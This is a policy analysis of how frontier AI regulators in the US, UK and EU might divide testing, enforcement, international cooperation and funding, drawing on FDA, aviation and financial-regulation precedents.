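In the United States, Thomas would divide CAISI, the existing testing body, between the regulator and NIST. His plan for an industry-run SRO needs a government agency to supervise it, and he would build that agency around CAISI's pre-release model evaluations and its coordination of other agencies. The new agency could stay in the Commerce Department but would leave NIST, which is not a regulator. CAISI's standards work, international work and assessments of foreign adversaries' models would stay at NIST.

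The plan would give the supervisor the expertise it needs to judge the SRO's rules. It would also protect NIST's reputation as a neutral place where companies can discuss standards without worrying about fines.

Dividing the testing work makes less sense. Measuring a Chinese model's hacking ability takes much the same skills and equipment as measuring an American model's. Under Thomas's plan, the supervisor would test one and NIST the other, so the government would have to hire two teams from a very small pool of people or have one body keep borrowing staff from the other. The standards staff would also lose daily contact with the people who know which tests fail in practice. A shared laboratory that ran tests for both bodies on request would avoid some of these problems.

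Thomas proposes a second separation inside the SRO, between the enforcement staff who audit developers and the technical staff who design the tests. That seems sensible, because a person who designed a test may be reluctant to admit that a company has found a way round it. To keep information flowing, each developer would name a safety officer, and these officers would form a committee that could warn the SRO's board directly about new risks. Employees seem unlikely to report their own employer's problems to a body that can punish it, though they might report problems common to the whole industry.

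### A laboratory outside the civil service

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a third arrangement, a research centre that the Commerce Department would fund but an outside organisation would run. NASA funds the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in this way, and Caltech manages it. The department would choose the questions, and the laboratory would decide how to answer them. The federation suggests either starting with a few dozen researchers, for a few tens of millions of dollars a year, or building a much larger laboratory that could also lead on international standards. It estimates that recent centres of this kind took about 18 months to set up.

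Such a laboratory would have more scientific freedom than a government office, but only while its sponsor allowed it. The federation notes that the Energy Department increased oversight of its own laboratories after concerns about how it managed them, which led to complaints of micromanagement. The proposed laboratory would also support the export of American AI products and help determine which models need export controls. A finding that a model was dangerous could therefore hurt sales the laboratory was meant to encourage. Developers would also have good reason to be guarded with the laboratory, since export controls took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026.

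### What may the enforcers do with the findings?

These designs put the testers in different buildings, but a developer will care more about what can happen after a bad result.

| Design | Who tests frontier models before release | Who could act on a dangerous result |
|---|---|---|
| Britain in 2026 | AISI, if the developer agrees | The developer; the government has no power designed for this |
| Commons committee | AISI | A separate regulator |
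| ControlAI's plan for Britain | AISI, as the regulator | AISI |
| Thomas's plan | The SRO and its government supervisor | The SRO, or the supervisor for major violations |

Under the committee's plan, if the new regulator can stop a release because of AISI's findings, developers will treat an AISI test as an enforcement test and be much less candid, even though AISI remains formally separate. If AISI keeps its findings from the regulator to preserve trust, the regulator will have to repeat the tests or decide without the best evidence. NASA deals with this by removing pilots' names, but that would hardly work with only a handful of frontier developers, because a description of what a model can do would let anyone in the field guess which company built it.

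A better solution is to limit how the regulator may use information that developers volunteer. The law could require developers to submit their models for standard tests and to report serious incidents, and the regulator could use the results and reports in any proceeding. If a developer volunteered other information, such as an engineer's worry about an untested weakness, the regulator could use it to stop an imminent catastrophe but not to impose a fine. Developers would have less reason to hide problems, and AISI would never have to withhold a finding when doing so might endanger lives. The protection should not cover information that the developer already had to report, or companies would volunteer their violations to escape the penalties.

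In Britain the regulator could hold the power to demand access and use it when AISI asked. AISI would then run most of the tests, and developers would not have to repeat them for the regulator. The regulator would still need its own small technical staff to rerun a few tests each year and notice weak arguments. Otherwise it would depend on AISI as completely as AISI now depends on the developers, and nobody at the regulator could explain the evidence when a company's lawyers challenged a decision to stop a release.

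## Who should deal with foreign regulators, and what may they share?

A model released in California can be on sale in London and Paris the same day, so one government's test results are useful to many others. An AI regulator therefore needs staff who deal with its foreign counterparts. Their hardest decisions are about what to share, because the most useful findings are often trade secrets or classified.

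### The work of an international office

| Task | Example | Who does it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint testing | Two institutes run the same hacking test on a model | CAISI, AISI and similar institutes |
| Common definitions | Governments agree on what counts as a serious incident | Testing institutes and standards bodies |
| Incident alerts | A regulator warns others that thieves have stolen a model's weights | No dedicated system; officials rely on their existing contacts |
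| Mutual recognition | Britain accepts a Japanese test and doesn't repeat it | Nobody, for frontier models |
| Treaty support | Engineers tell diplomats whether anyone could check a proposed limit | Foreign ministries, with technical advice |

The other tasks depend on common definitions. If one country counts only incidents that hurt someone and another also counts near misses, their figures can't be compared. A speaker at a United Nations meeting similarly said that health systems and courts in different countries cannot responsibly adopt each other's AI tools if those countries define risks differently or use incompatible audit results.

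The main forum for this work is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which Britain coordinates. Until December 2025 it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China is not a member. By July 2026 the network had completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, which is voluntary and covers choosing benchmarks and making results comparable. Members also have national interests; NIST (2026), for example, stated that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

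In the EU, the AI Office and its international adviser handle foreign coordination, while most of the American bills don't assign it to anyone. In aviation, the State Department negotiates an agreement with a foreign government, and the FAA works out the technical procedures with the foreign regulator. This division is sensible because diplomats can commit the country but can't tell whether a foreign laboratory tests aircraft properly.

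### How mutual recognition works

Suppose the United States and Britain each had a regulator that approved frontier models and wanted to spare developers a second set of tests. They would first have to decide whether to accept only each other's test results or each other's approvals as well. Accepting test results is a smaller step, because Britain could trust the American measurement of a model's hacking ability and still decide the model was too dangerous to release.

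The regulators would then compare their rules. If both standards covered weapons and hacking but only the British one covered manipulation, Britain would keep its own test for manipulation. Next, each regulator's engineers would watch the other's tests, repeat some of them, and ask whether the testers depended on developers for money. The two regulators would probably test the same models in parallel for a year or more before either relied on the other.

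After that, the American regulator would send Britain a certificate and the supporting evidence for each new model, and Britain would have a fixed period to object. Both countries would have to report later incidents, changes to the model and withdrawn approvals. Either could suspend the arrangement.

Britain would need to verify at least that it was getting the model the Americans had tested. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, makes this fairly easy for the weights, because changing a single weight changes the code. But developers also add filters and instructions, which may differ between countries, so the certificate would have to cover those too. Britain would also need to know how many attempts and which tools the testers had given the model, and be able to rerun a few tests itself. This would require a legal right of access, which AISI lacks.

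Agreements between regulators can take a long time to put into practice. The United States and the EU signed an agreement in 1998 that was meant to let them recognise each other's inspections of drug factories, but the FDA did not finish assessing the inspectorates of all the EU's member states until 2019. The agreement still doesn't cover the approval of new drugs, which each side decides for itself.

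### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators rely on each other more than most regulators do. Under an agreement in force since 2011, the FAA takes the lead on American aircraft and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on European ones, while the other agency concentrates on selected features. The FAA certified the 737 MAX on 8 March 2017, and EASA accepted it on 27 March.

EASA was relying on the FAA, which had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing employees. A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the certification documents had not treated the flight-control software involved in the two crashes as one complete function. A European engineer who read the American file carefully might therefore still have missed the danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, a foreign regulator that trusted an American finding about AI would similarly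 be trusting an auditor, who would be relying partly on the developer's documents.

After the second MAX crash on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day and EASA the day after that, while the FAA waited until 13 March. On 1 April EASA told the FAA that it would approve Boeing's design changes itself and carry out a wider review. EASA's pilots flew the modified aircraft in September 2020. EASA let the MAX return to service in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. It added a few conditions, including a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning.

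The European review changed the aircraft little, and it's hard to know whether a full review in 2017 would have caught the fault. The two agencies kept their agreement. The stronger lesson is that EASA could act before the FAA in the days after the crash because it still had its own engineers and the legal power to ground an American aircraft. A country that recognises foreign AI approvals should likewise keep its own technical experts and the legal power to suspend a system approved abroad.

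### When one country refuses and another approves

A second regulator's review can prevent serious harm. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA examiner, received an application to sell thalidomide, which was already on sale in West Germany and Britain. She kept asking for better evidence of safety, and the drug never went on general sale in the United States. Elsewhere it caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. If the United States had automatically recognized the German decision, the drug would have caused the same harm there.

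Whether separate reviews make AI safer depends on how the developer releases the model. Suppose two regulators each independently catch 80 per cent of dangerous models (an invented figure).

| Arrangement | Share of dangerous models that reach users in both countries |
|---|---|
| One regulator tests, the other accepts the result | 20% |
| Both test, and each can keep the model out of its own country | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% |
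| Both test, but approval in either country is enough to publish the weights | 1 − 0.8² = 36% |

A company that runs a model on its own servers can block users in a country that refused to approve the model, though some will evade the block. If the company publishes the weights in the more lenient country, people everywhere can download them, and the other country's refusal achieves little. In that case two separate regulators are worse than one, because the developer gets two chances at approval. The figures also depend on the regulators' mistakes being unrelated. If both use the same flawed benchmark, the second test adds much less.

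It would therefore make sense for countries to decide separately whether to allow models that run on company servers, but to agree that if any of them refuses approval, the weights can't be published until they have reviewed the evidence together. Some governments would surely object to giving a foreign regulator even a temporary veto over their own companies.

### Google's reciprocity plan

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes an industry-funded regulator called FARO. Google hopes other governments will sign reciprocity agreements with the United States, so that models FARO verified "would be automatically verified in reciprocal jurisdictions". Thomas describes the long-term goal as a system in which each country tests its own firms' models and accepts other countries' approvals.

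If a full set of tests cost $8 million, a developer selling in the US, the UK and the EU would save $16 million by taking them once instead of three times. Executives from Meta and Microsoft told a parliamentary committee they would welcome more consistent global standards, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*.

But Google's plan would make it hard for foreign regulators to check what they were accepting. Companies could respond to an auditor's findings and plan corrections before the report became final, and the report would then go to FARO in confidence. A British official might see the auditor's conclusion but not the evidence for it. Google also wants FARO to define a frontier model by whether it can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The EU's code of practice covers loss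 of control and harmful manipulation as well, so the AI Office would still have to examine those risks.

The bargain is also lopsided. Europe and America both build large airliners, so each needs the other's approval. In AI, most frontier developers are American, so the United States would give up very little by promising to accept foreign approvals. Nguyen and colleagues expect officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an American industry-funded body judge international standards, and they would reserve seats on it for allied governments. Seats would help, but access to the evidence matters more. A better first agreement would recognise the results of individual tests for risks that both sides measure, and let the importing regulator rerun those tests.

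### Trade secrets and classified findings

An American official who passes a developer's trade secrets to a foreign regulator without legal authority commits a crime, so an AI statute would have to authorise the exchange. The FDA already has such an arrangement with European regulators. In 2017 the EU formally committed to protecting confidential information, and the FDA became able to send it complete inspection reports. An AI law could allow similar exchanges and add penalties for leaks. It should also stop the receiving government from giving the information to its own developers, which American companies would fear most.

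Classified findings are harder to share. Suppose CAISI finds that a model can break into a control system that water companies use in both America and Britain. The British need to know, but a full description of the attack would be dangerous if it leaked. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure for an American body: unclassified ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of what the model can do. They want to settle these levels before the first classified finding, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set limits.

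Allies could use the same levels, but intelligence services usually forbid recipients from passing on a secret without the original owner's consent. AISI might receive an American finding that it could not share with the EU's AI Office, even if the same control system ran half of Europe's waterworks. To avoid this, the regulator could write an unclassified warning at the same time as the secret report, telling water companies which product to fix and how urgently, without explaining the attack.

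Canada's testing institute has suggested a similar compromise for published evaluations, according to AISI. Evaluators would explain the purpose and method of a test but withhold dangerous data and working jailbreaks. Withholding material also protects the test, since questions that appear online can end up in a model's training data.

A reasonable set of rules might look like this:

| Information | Allied regulators | A rival state |
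|---|---|---|
| General test method and overall rating | Yes | Yes |
| Full report containing trade secrets | Yes, with a legal duty to protect it | No |
| Working attack or weapon design | Only cleared staff who need it for a defence | No |
| Warning of an escaped or stolen model | At once | At once, without technical details |

### Cooperating with a rival

The last row of that table would be hard to put into practice. Under Thomas's plan, NIST would keep both international coordination and the assessment of foreign adversaries' models. This would save resources, but Chinese officials would have good reason to think that anything they told the coordination team would reach the team assessing Chinese models. CAISI already has this problem. When it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick used the results to argue that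 relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The evaluation may well have been accurate, but a government that promotes its own companies' products is not convincing as a neutral judge.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers of the Cold War may be a better model. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to set them up to exchange notices of missile launches and similar events in fixed formats. The American centre was in the State Department. Its staff could do this work without trusting the Soviet government, and other American agencies could keep spying on the Soviets. Similar centres for AI could exchange a few kinds of warning, such as the theft of a dangerous model or the loss of control over one, while intelligence agencies and testing institutes continued to assess the rival country separately.

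The Great American AI Act draft took a different approach to China by setting a condition about World Trade Organization rules. That condition may be a reasonable test for joining a coalition on technical standards, but a country's tariffs and subsidies are weak evidence of whether it would report an escaped model.

### Why should foreign firms obey rules they can't vote on?

Any country can set conditions for products sold in its market. Thomas would make foreign AI developers follow the rules of his proposed self-regulatory organisation but would not let them vote or sit on its board. He points out that foreign companies already list their shares on American exchanges under rules they did not write. Foreign staff could not normally get clearance for classified weapons tests, and he thinks Congress should not let a Chinese company vote on rules for models in the United States.

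This argument is convincing for Chinese companies and classified tests, but less so for a company such as Mistral, because an SRO's voting members would be its direct competitors. Foreign firms may also dislike laws made by Congress, but competitors such as OpenAI and Google don't vote on those. Foreign firms should therefore be able to comment on draft rules and appeal to the supervising agency and the courts, neither of which requires a vote in the SRO.

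Thomas would enforce the rules through American intermediaries. Cloud companies and resellers could not offer a foreign closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, until the SRO had certified the version for the US market. Determined individuals would still find ways to use uncertified models, but businesses account for most use, and they rarely want to break the law to save money on AI.

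Open-weight models have no such gatekeeper, and their developers have little reason to pay for American tests, so Thomas wants the public registry of tested models. If a model failed, whoever submitted it could add safeguards and pay for another test. Businesses could deploy only registered models and would have to declare, under penalty, that they had not fine-tuned them to weaken the safeguards or add dangerous abilities.

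A registry would not stop a criminal from running an unregistered model at home. It might also encourage companies to keep using a model long after new techniques had made its safeguards easy to remove, so the regulator would need to retest models and take some off the list. Still, Britain has a similar need. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that most of the advanced models come from American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction, and that open-weight models are hard to control once released.

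Regulators can also begin mutual recognition most easily with open-weight models, because every government can download the same file, check its hash and repeat a partner's test without asking the developer for anything.

### An international AI agency

If each pair of countries needed its own recognition agreement, ten countries would need 45. An international agency could instead write one standard and check whether each country's regulator met it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, suggested the International Civil Aviation Organization as a model, according to PBS News' *Day 3 of the 2025 United Nations General Assembly* (2025). That organisation sets minimum standards and audits governments, but it does not certify aircraft.

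The most detailed plan here borrows from nuclear energy. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of the network of testing institutes. It would develop safeguards, monitor whether countries followed them, and later try out audits and inspections of data centres. A separate agreement would bar exports of advanced chips to countries without a certified system of regulation. Belfield argues this could work because so few companies make the chips. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers, compared with six to 59 for the nuclear goods governments already control.

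The chips would give countries a strong reason to join, which most international agreements lack. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, used a similar incentive by restricting trade in the harmful chemicals with countries outside the treaty. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a group of scientists, similarly suggests making access to markets depend on compliance with global standards.

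Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training split across many sites, made huge data centres unnecessary. The nuclear precedent also has a weakness, since before 1991 Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited the sites it had declared. An AI agency would need the right to investigate undeclared data centres, and the United States and China would probably resist that more than anything else in the plan.

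Belfield's agency would also have two goals, spreading the benefits of AI and guarding against its dangers. Poorer countries would have little reason to join an agency that only carried out inspections. But having both goals would create the same conflict the old Atomic Energy Commission faced, so the agency should at least keep its inspectors apart from the staff who help countries obtain AI.

### The G20 plan

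Political support for some kind of agreement grew in autumn 2026. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that in November UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a common framework within a year and wanted them to share information about serious incidents and near misses.

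Britain hopes to turn this into an agreement when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office calls it the "Manchester Compact", and it would be based on the four principles Burnham announced in November. AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The Commons committee has asked for evidence on a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027, which would be more ambitious.

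Unlike a G20 declaration, a convention legally binds the countries that ratify it. Ratification can take years, and AI may have changed a lot by then. To deal with this, Russell proposes a framework convention, which sets general duties and leaves the technical details to later updates. The Montreal Protocol worked roughly this way, since its members could tighten limits on chemicals it already covered without ratifying a new treaty.

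The government is putting international agreement ahead of a domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This makes some sense, because a British law could not reach most developers' laboratories. But Britain would be asking other countries to accept independent checks that its own law doesn't require, and its negotiators would have no working system to show them. The request would be more credible if Britain first passed a modest law on incident reports and access for AISI.

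One advantage of the G20 over the testing network is that China belongs to it. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the plan needs both the US and China. Getting them to agree will be difficult. China spent the summer promoting its own Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Autonomous Signal's *The Governance Architecture Race* (2026). The White House has had American developers withhold models even from Britain, a close ally.

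A compact that both countries would sign in 2027 is therefore unlikely to include inspections or a licence. It might include an agreed definition of a serious incident, a standard form for reporting one, and an office in each country with staff to answer calls at night.

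## How do money and staffing shift the balance between the offices?

Even if a legislature gives a regulator's offices equal rank, it can decide which one dominates through how it funds them. If licence fees support a hundred reviewers while the standards and research offices share ten people on the ordinary budget, the reviewers will shape how the agency works. Budgets and headcounts are therefore a better guide to what a regulator is likely to do than its organisation chart is.

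### Who works at the EU AI Office?

The two units that supervise AI, safety and compliance, employ about half the staff of the EU AI Office, which has six units. In mid-2026 the office had more than 140 people, over 40 of them in the safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. By August the safety and compliance units together employed 71, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts to these two units during 2027, which would bring them to about three-fifths of the staff if the other units stay the same size.

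That may still be too few. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a European think tank, that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The two units would have about 111 by the end of 2027, and the compliance unit also handles other parts of the AI Act. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has argued for at least 200.

The office has also had trouble filling its senior posts. In autumn 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, its safety unit had no head, which is a disadvantage for any unit in disputes with units that have a permanent one. The office also had no lead scientific adviser, although applications for that job had closed the previous December. Hiring took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Only EU citizens could apply, and there was informal pressure to balance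 27 nationalities. The office has since appointed the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate as adviser.

Britain hired faster than the EU. In August 2025 AISI had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. It had started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. It could pay more than usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025. AISI has no legal powers, but its technical staff that year was about twice the size of the EU safety unit's entire staff a year later.

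### $10 million, $20 million or $100 million

American legislators disagree by a factor of ten about how much to spend on a testing body. For the 2026 financial year, Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million, according to Roll Call. The House Science Committee's bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said that was too little for the centre's responsibilities. Obernolte's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) would have raised the figure to $100 million, but he withdrew it and accepted that nobody yet knew the right amount.

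The June discussion draft, Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), had already proposed $100 million a year for three years. It would also let CAISI charge auditors and large developers fees to recover its costs. The FRONTIER Act authorises no money, and its registration fee would cover only the cost of handling developers' disclosure statements. The Under Secretary would have to meet the 180-day deadlines for the bill's rules with whatever staff and money the Secretary of Commerce could spare. A Secretary who disliked the rules could therefore delay them by providing too little of either, without objecting to the rules themselves.

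The November revision would at least give Congress an office to fund, led by a Senate-confirmed head. The size of that office's budget is still an open question.

Even the $100 million would not be guaranteed. An authorisation sets out what Congress may later spend, and a separate appropriation provides the money, often much less than the authorised amount. Fees would be more dependable under the June draft, because CAISI could spend them without waiting for an appropriation. However, the whole section on CAISI, including its fees, would expire three years after enactment, which might discourage engineers from leaving a company to work there.

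### Taxes, fees and levies

A regulator that charged $500,000 for each licence application and received 40 a year would raise $20 million, as much as the House Science bill would authorise for all of CAISI. If the law let the agency spend those fees only on reviewing applications, the licensing office would grow with the number of applications, while the people who study incidents would depend on the annual budget.

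Thomas would fund his self-regulatory organisation (SRO) through a levy on companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. The levy would also cover foreign and open-weight models whenever they ran on American infrastructure, and no single developer could threaten to withhold a large share of the budget. The statute would set a minimum and a maximum rate as a percentage of spending on computing.

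| Source of money | Who pays | Office it tends to favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General taxes | The public | Whichever one the legislature is watching | The budget can fall after an unpopular decision |
| Licence fees | Applicants | Licensing | Applicants expect speed in return |
| Levy on computing | Cloud companies, then their customers | None in particular, so it suits standards and research | Income rises and falls with the industry |

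The levy looks best for work that has no paying customer, but it gives the regulator a small financial interest in the industry's growth. For example, a levy of 0.05 per cent on $400 billion of spending (both figures are invented) would raise $200 million. If the regulator ordered a pause that cut spending by a tenth, it would lose $20 million of its budget. A reserve fund would deal with most of that problem.

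Taxes are still the natural way to fund work on standards, because nobody should be able to bargain over the budget for writing the standards that regulate them. Nguyen and colleagues propose a ban on using AI companies' money for that work, which would also rule out the computing levy and donations from anyone whose fortune came from AI shares.

### Drug fees that came with deadlines

The FDA's experience since 1992 shows how fees can change the balance inside an agency. That year Congress let it collect substantial fees from drug companies, and the agency promised quicker decisions in return. By 2008 it aimed to decide 90 per cent of standard applications within ten months and priority ones within six. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The faster reviews benefited patients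 who needed those drugs.

For the first ten years, the fees could pay for reviews but not for monitoring drugs already on sale. From 2002 the FDA could spend some of the money on monitoring drugs for two or three years after approval, and in 2007 Congress removed that time limit. To collect fees, the agency also had to maintain its tax-funded spending on reviews, so when the rest of its budget was tight, it had to cut other work. These rules probably contributed to the imbalance between the approval and safety offices that the Vioxx affair exposed.

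The drug companies had an obvious reason to pay for faster reviews, but no such reason to fund a search for faults in drugs they were already selling. AI developers would be in the same position, so a regulator that negotiated its fees with them would probably end up with a well-staffed licensing office and an underfunded incident team.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on how deadlines might affect the quality of decisions. They compared drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. They then checked which later left the market for safety reasons or received a black-box warning, the strongest on an American drug label.

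The FDA found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter published corrected figures that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both the original figures and the corrected ones, which cover drugs approved between 1993 and 2005.

| Version | Severe safety problems, approved near a deadline | Severe safety problems, approved at other times |
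|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | 14% | 3% |
| July 2008 | 15% of 88 drugs (about 13) | 5% of 226 drugs (about 11) |

The near-deadline drugs went from having nearly five times the rate of problems to three times. Carpenter admitted leaving out "four or five" black-box warnings but said the FDA's own records also lacked many. He released his data and a 151-page memo so others could check.

If timing made no difference, a gap as large as the corrected one would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. But the number of drugs is small. At the 5 per cent rate, about four of the 88 would have run into trouble, so the finding depends on roughly nine extra drugs. Classifying a few warnings differently could change it noticeably.

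It is also hard to show that the deadline caused the problems. A drug with ambiguous evidence takes longer to review than an obviously good one, so it may reach the deadline and cause trouble later even if nobody rushed. The percentages alone can't rule this out, because the comparison group contains both quick approvals and late ones.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a later study of FDA approvals, found that decisions piled up before deadlines and again linked time pressure to safety problems. *Time Enough for Safety* (Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli) disputed that link. Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also answered the 2008 study, so both sides were partly defending earlier positions.

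Deadlines seem to bunch decisions together. It is plausible, but not established, that they make drugs less safe. The FDA could meet a deadline by refusing a drug or asking for more evidence, so deadlines never forced it to approve anything. Still, a reviewer short of time may find an approval easier to write than a refusal that the company will contest.

The review windows under discussion in Washington for an AI regulator last up to 30 or 90 days, much shorter than the FDA's ten months. The regulator should be able to extend a review for a stated technical reason without losing fee income, and it should publish how many approvals it grants in the last few days before a deadline. Outsiders could then see if those models later caused more incidents than others, and ask why.

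### Industry money and the SRO's board

Nguyen and colleagues compare industry-funded evaluation to the credit-rating market, where a bank that disliked one agency's opinion could take its business to another, so agencies lost money by being strict. Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

The comparison fits the FRONTIER Act's private auditors better than it fits an SRO, because a developer could not leave a compulsory SRO for a more lenient one. Developers would have to influence it from inside, mainly through its board.

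The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers, currently has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to Thomas. If all 22 vote, a rule needs 12 votes to pass, so the public governors can pass one over the industry's objections only if they all agree. The industry governors need to persuade two public governors to pass a weaker rule, but only one to block a stronger rule with a tie. The public majority is thin, especially on technical questions, where governors from outside the industry may defer to colleagues who know more.

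Conflicts of interest among the public governors may also gradually move the board away from the public's priorities, which Nguyen and colleagues call "composition drift." Thomas gives the formal definition of independence as having no material business relationship with an industry member. A governor could meet that definition and still hope for a job with an industry member.

Thomas wants independent governors to outnumber industry ones by two or three, with staggered terms of more than four years. Member companies would elect the industry governors together, so no seat would belong to a single firm. Only the board could remove its members, which would protect them from a president who can dismiss agency heads. These precautions are sensible, but his method of choosing independent governors is riskier. A candidate would need majorities among both the sitting independent governors and the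 industry ones. Thomas wants people whom the companies will respect, but the companies could use this rule to reject anyone likely to be strict. The government supervisor could veto a candidate but could not appoint someone the industry had rejected.

Letting the industry governors comment on independent candidates but not vote on them would be safer. The supervisor should also approve both the SRO's total budget and how the SRO divides it. If it approved only the total, a board could meet the minimum levy and still give its examiners very little.

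A company that pays an evaluator and also controls its access to the company's models can punish a bad report by cutting off either the money or the access. Nguyen and colleagues would put several years of funding and access, including access to unreleased systems, into the same agreement so that the company could not quietly withdraw either.

### Can a regulator afford good testers?

| Employer | Pay for technical staff |
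|---|---|
| EU AI Office, job postings in 2025 | $55,000 to $120,000, with little tax |
| CAISI under the June 2026 draft | Up to the US Vice President's official salary, roughly $290,000 |
| Thomas's SRO | About $1 million as a benchmark |

Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory give a government regulator the SRO's advantages, including freedom from civil service pay scales. He thinks it never will, because Congress does not write laws that let civil servants earn $1 million. The June draft only partly supports him. It would free CAISI from most federal rules on hiring and pay, and remove the limit of 15 experts that NIST can hire under an existing special authority. But its pay ceiling would be less than a third of his $1 million benchmark. The House Science bill kept a cap on the number of experts, after Obernolte withdrew an amendment to remove it.

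If CAISI spent half of a $100 million budget on technical pay, it could hire 50 people at $1 million each or about 170 at the salary ceiling in the June draft, before pensions and other costs. With a $20 million budget, it could hire ten or about 34. A regulator probably needs a few of the most expensive engineers to design tests and find weaknesses, and many more people to run the tests, read safety frameworks and question the results.

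AISI's record suggests that recruitment depends on more than money. It hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, although both companies could presumably have outbid it. Quick decisions, interesting work and access to unreleased models can make up for some of the difference in pay. The AI Office can offer legal powers that AISI lacks, but these will not help it recruit if applicants have to wait months for an answer.

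Pay also affects the balance inside an agency. If test designers can earn a senior salary only by managing licence reviews, the best of them will eventually move to licensing. A separate career path would let them reach the same grade through their work on tests, with their own chief deciding on promotions. It would also help the standards office keep people who remember why an old test failed.

### Moving between the regulator and the companies

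An engineer who earns $290,000 at a regulator and could earn $1 million at a developer gives up about $710,000 a year. Many engineers in this position will leave after a few years, and some may start thinking about their next employer while they are still judging its models.

The evidence from other agencies is mixed. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who left for private law firms had generally been tougher in enforcement. Winning hard cases makes a lawyer look valuable to future clients, and finding a dangerous flaw might make an AI tester look valuable to future employers in the same way. An examiner who judges whether a company's precautions are adequate, however, can more easily be lenient without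 anyone noticing.

After an examiner who had led the supervision of Riggs Bank took a job there, the US Congress barred senior bank examiners, for one year after leaving the government, from working for a bank they had recently supervised. A similar rule would suit AI, but there are so few frontier developers that it would cover most of the possible employers. The regulator should keep paying former staff during the ban, or good candidates may never join.

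Bringing in staff from industry is useful but risky. Thomas would have companies lend engineers to the SRO committees that draft rules, and Nguyen and colleagues would accept industry staff to build shared testing tools. Borrowed engineers know current techniques that permanent employees may not, but they go back to companies that have to pass the tests. They could safely build a tool for running many attempts at a hacking task, for example, but a permanent employee should decide how many attempts the standard requires and what counts as a pass. People the regulator hires from industry should have to sell their shares in AI companies before they judge any model.

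Nguyen and colleagues also want evaluation to become a lifelong profession. Among other things, they suggest paying for students' degrees in return for a period of public service, as American intelligence agencies do. Thomas suggests that the SRO license companies' safety officers, who could keep the license when they changed employers. An officer who might lose the license for signing a false report would have a personal reason to refuse, and could find work elsewhere afterwards.

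### Protecting the budgets of the weaker offices

The June draft would put CAISI's fees in a separate Treasury account, which would protect the centre from Congress's annual budget decisions. The director could spend the account on any of the centre's duties, from supervising auditors to studying the risks of advanced models. A director under pressure to license auditors quickly could therefore spend nearly all of it on licensing, leaving little for research.

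A ring-fenced budget, which managers cannot spend on anything else, would prevent this if it covered the right offices. The FDA's rule on tax-funded spending protected drug reviews, which the industry already wanted to pay for. An AI statute should instead protect standards, incident analysis and research, since nobody outside the agency will complain right away when that work falls behind.

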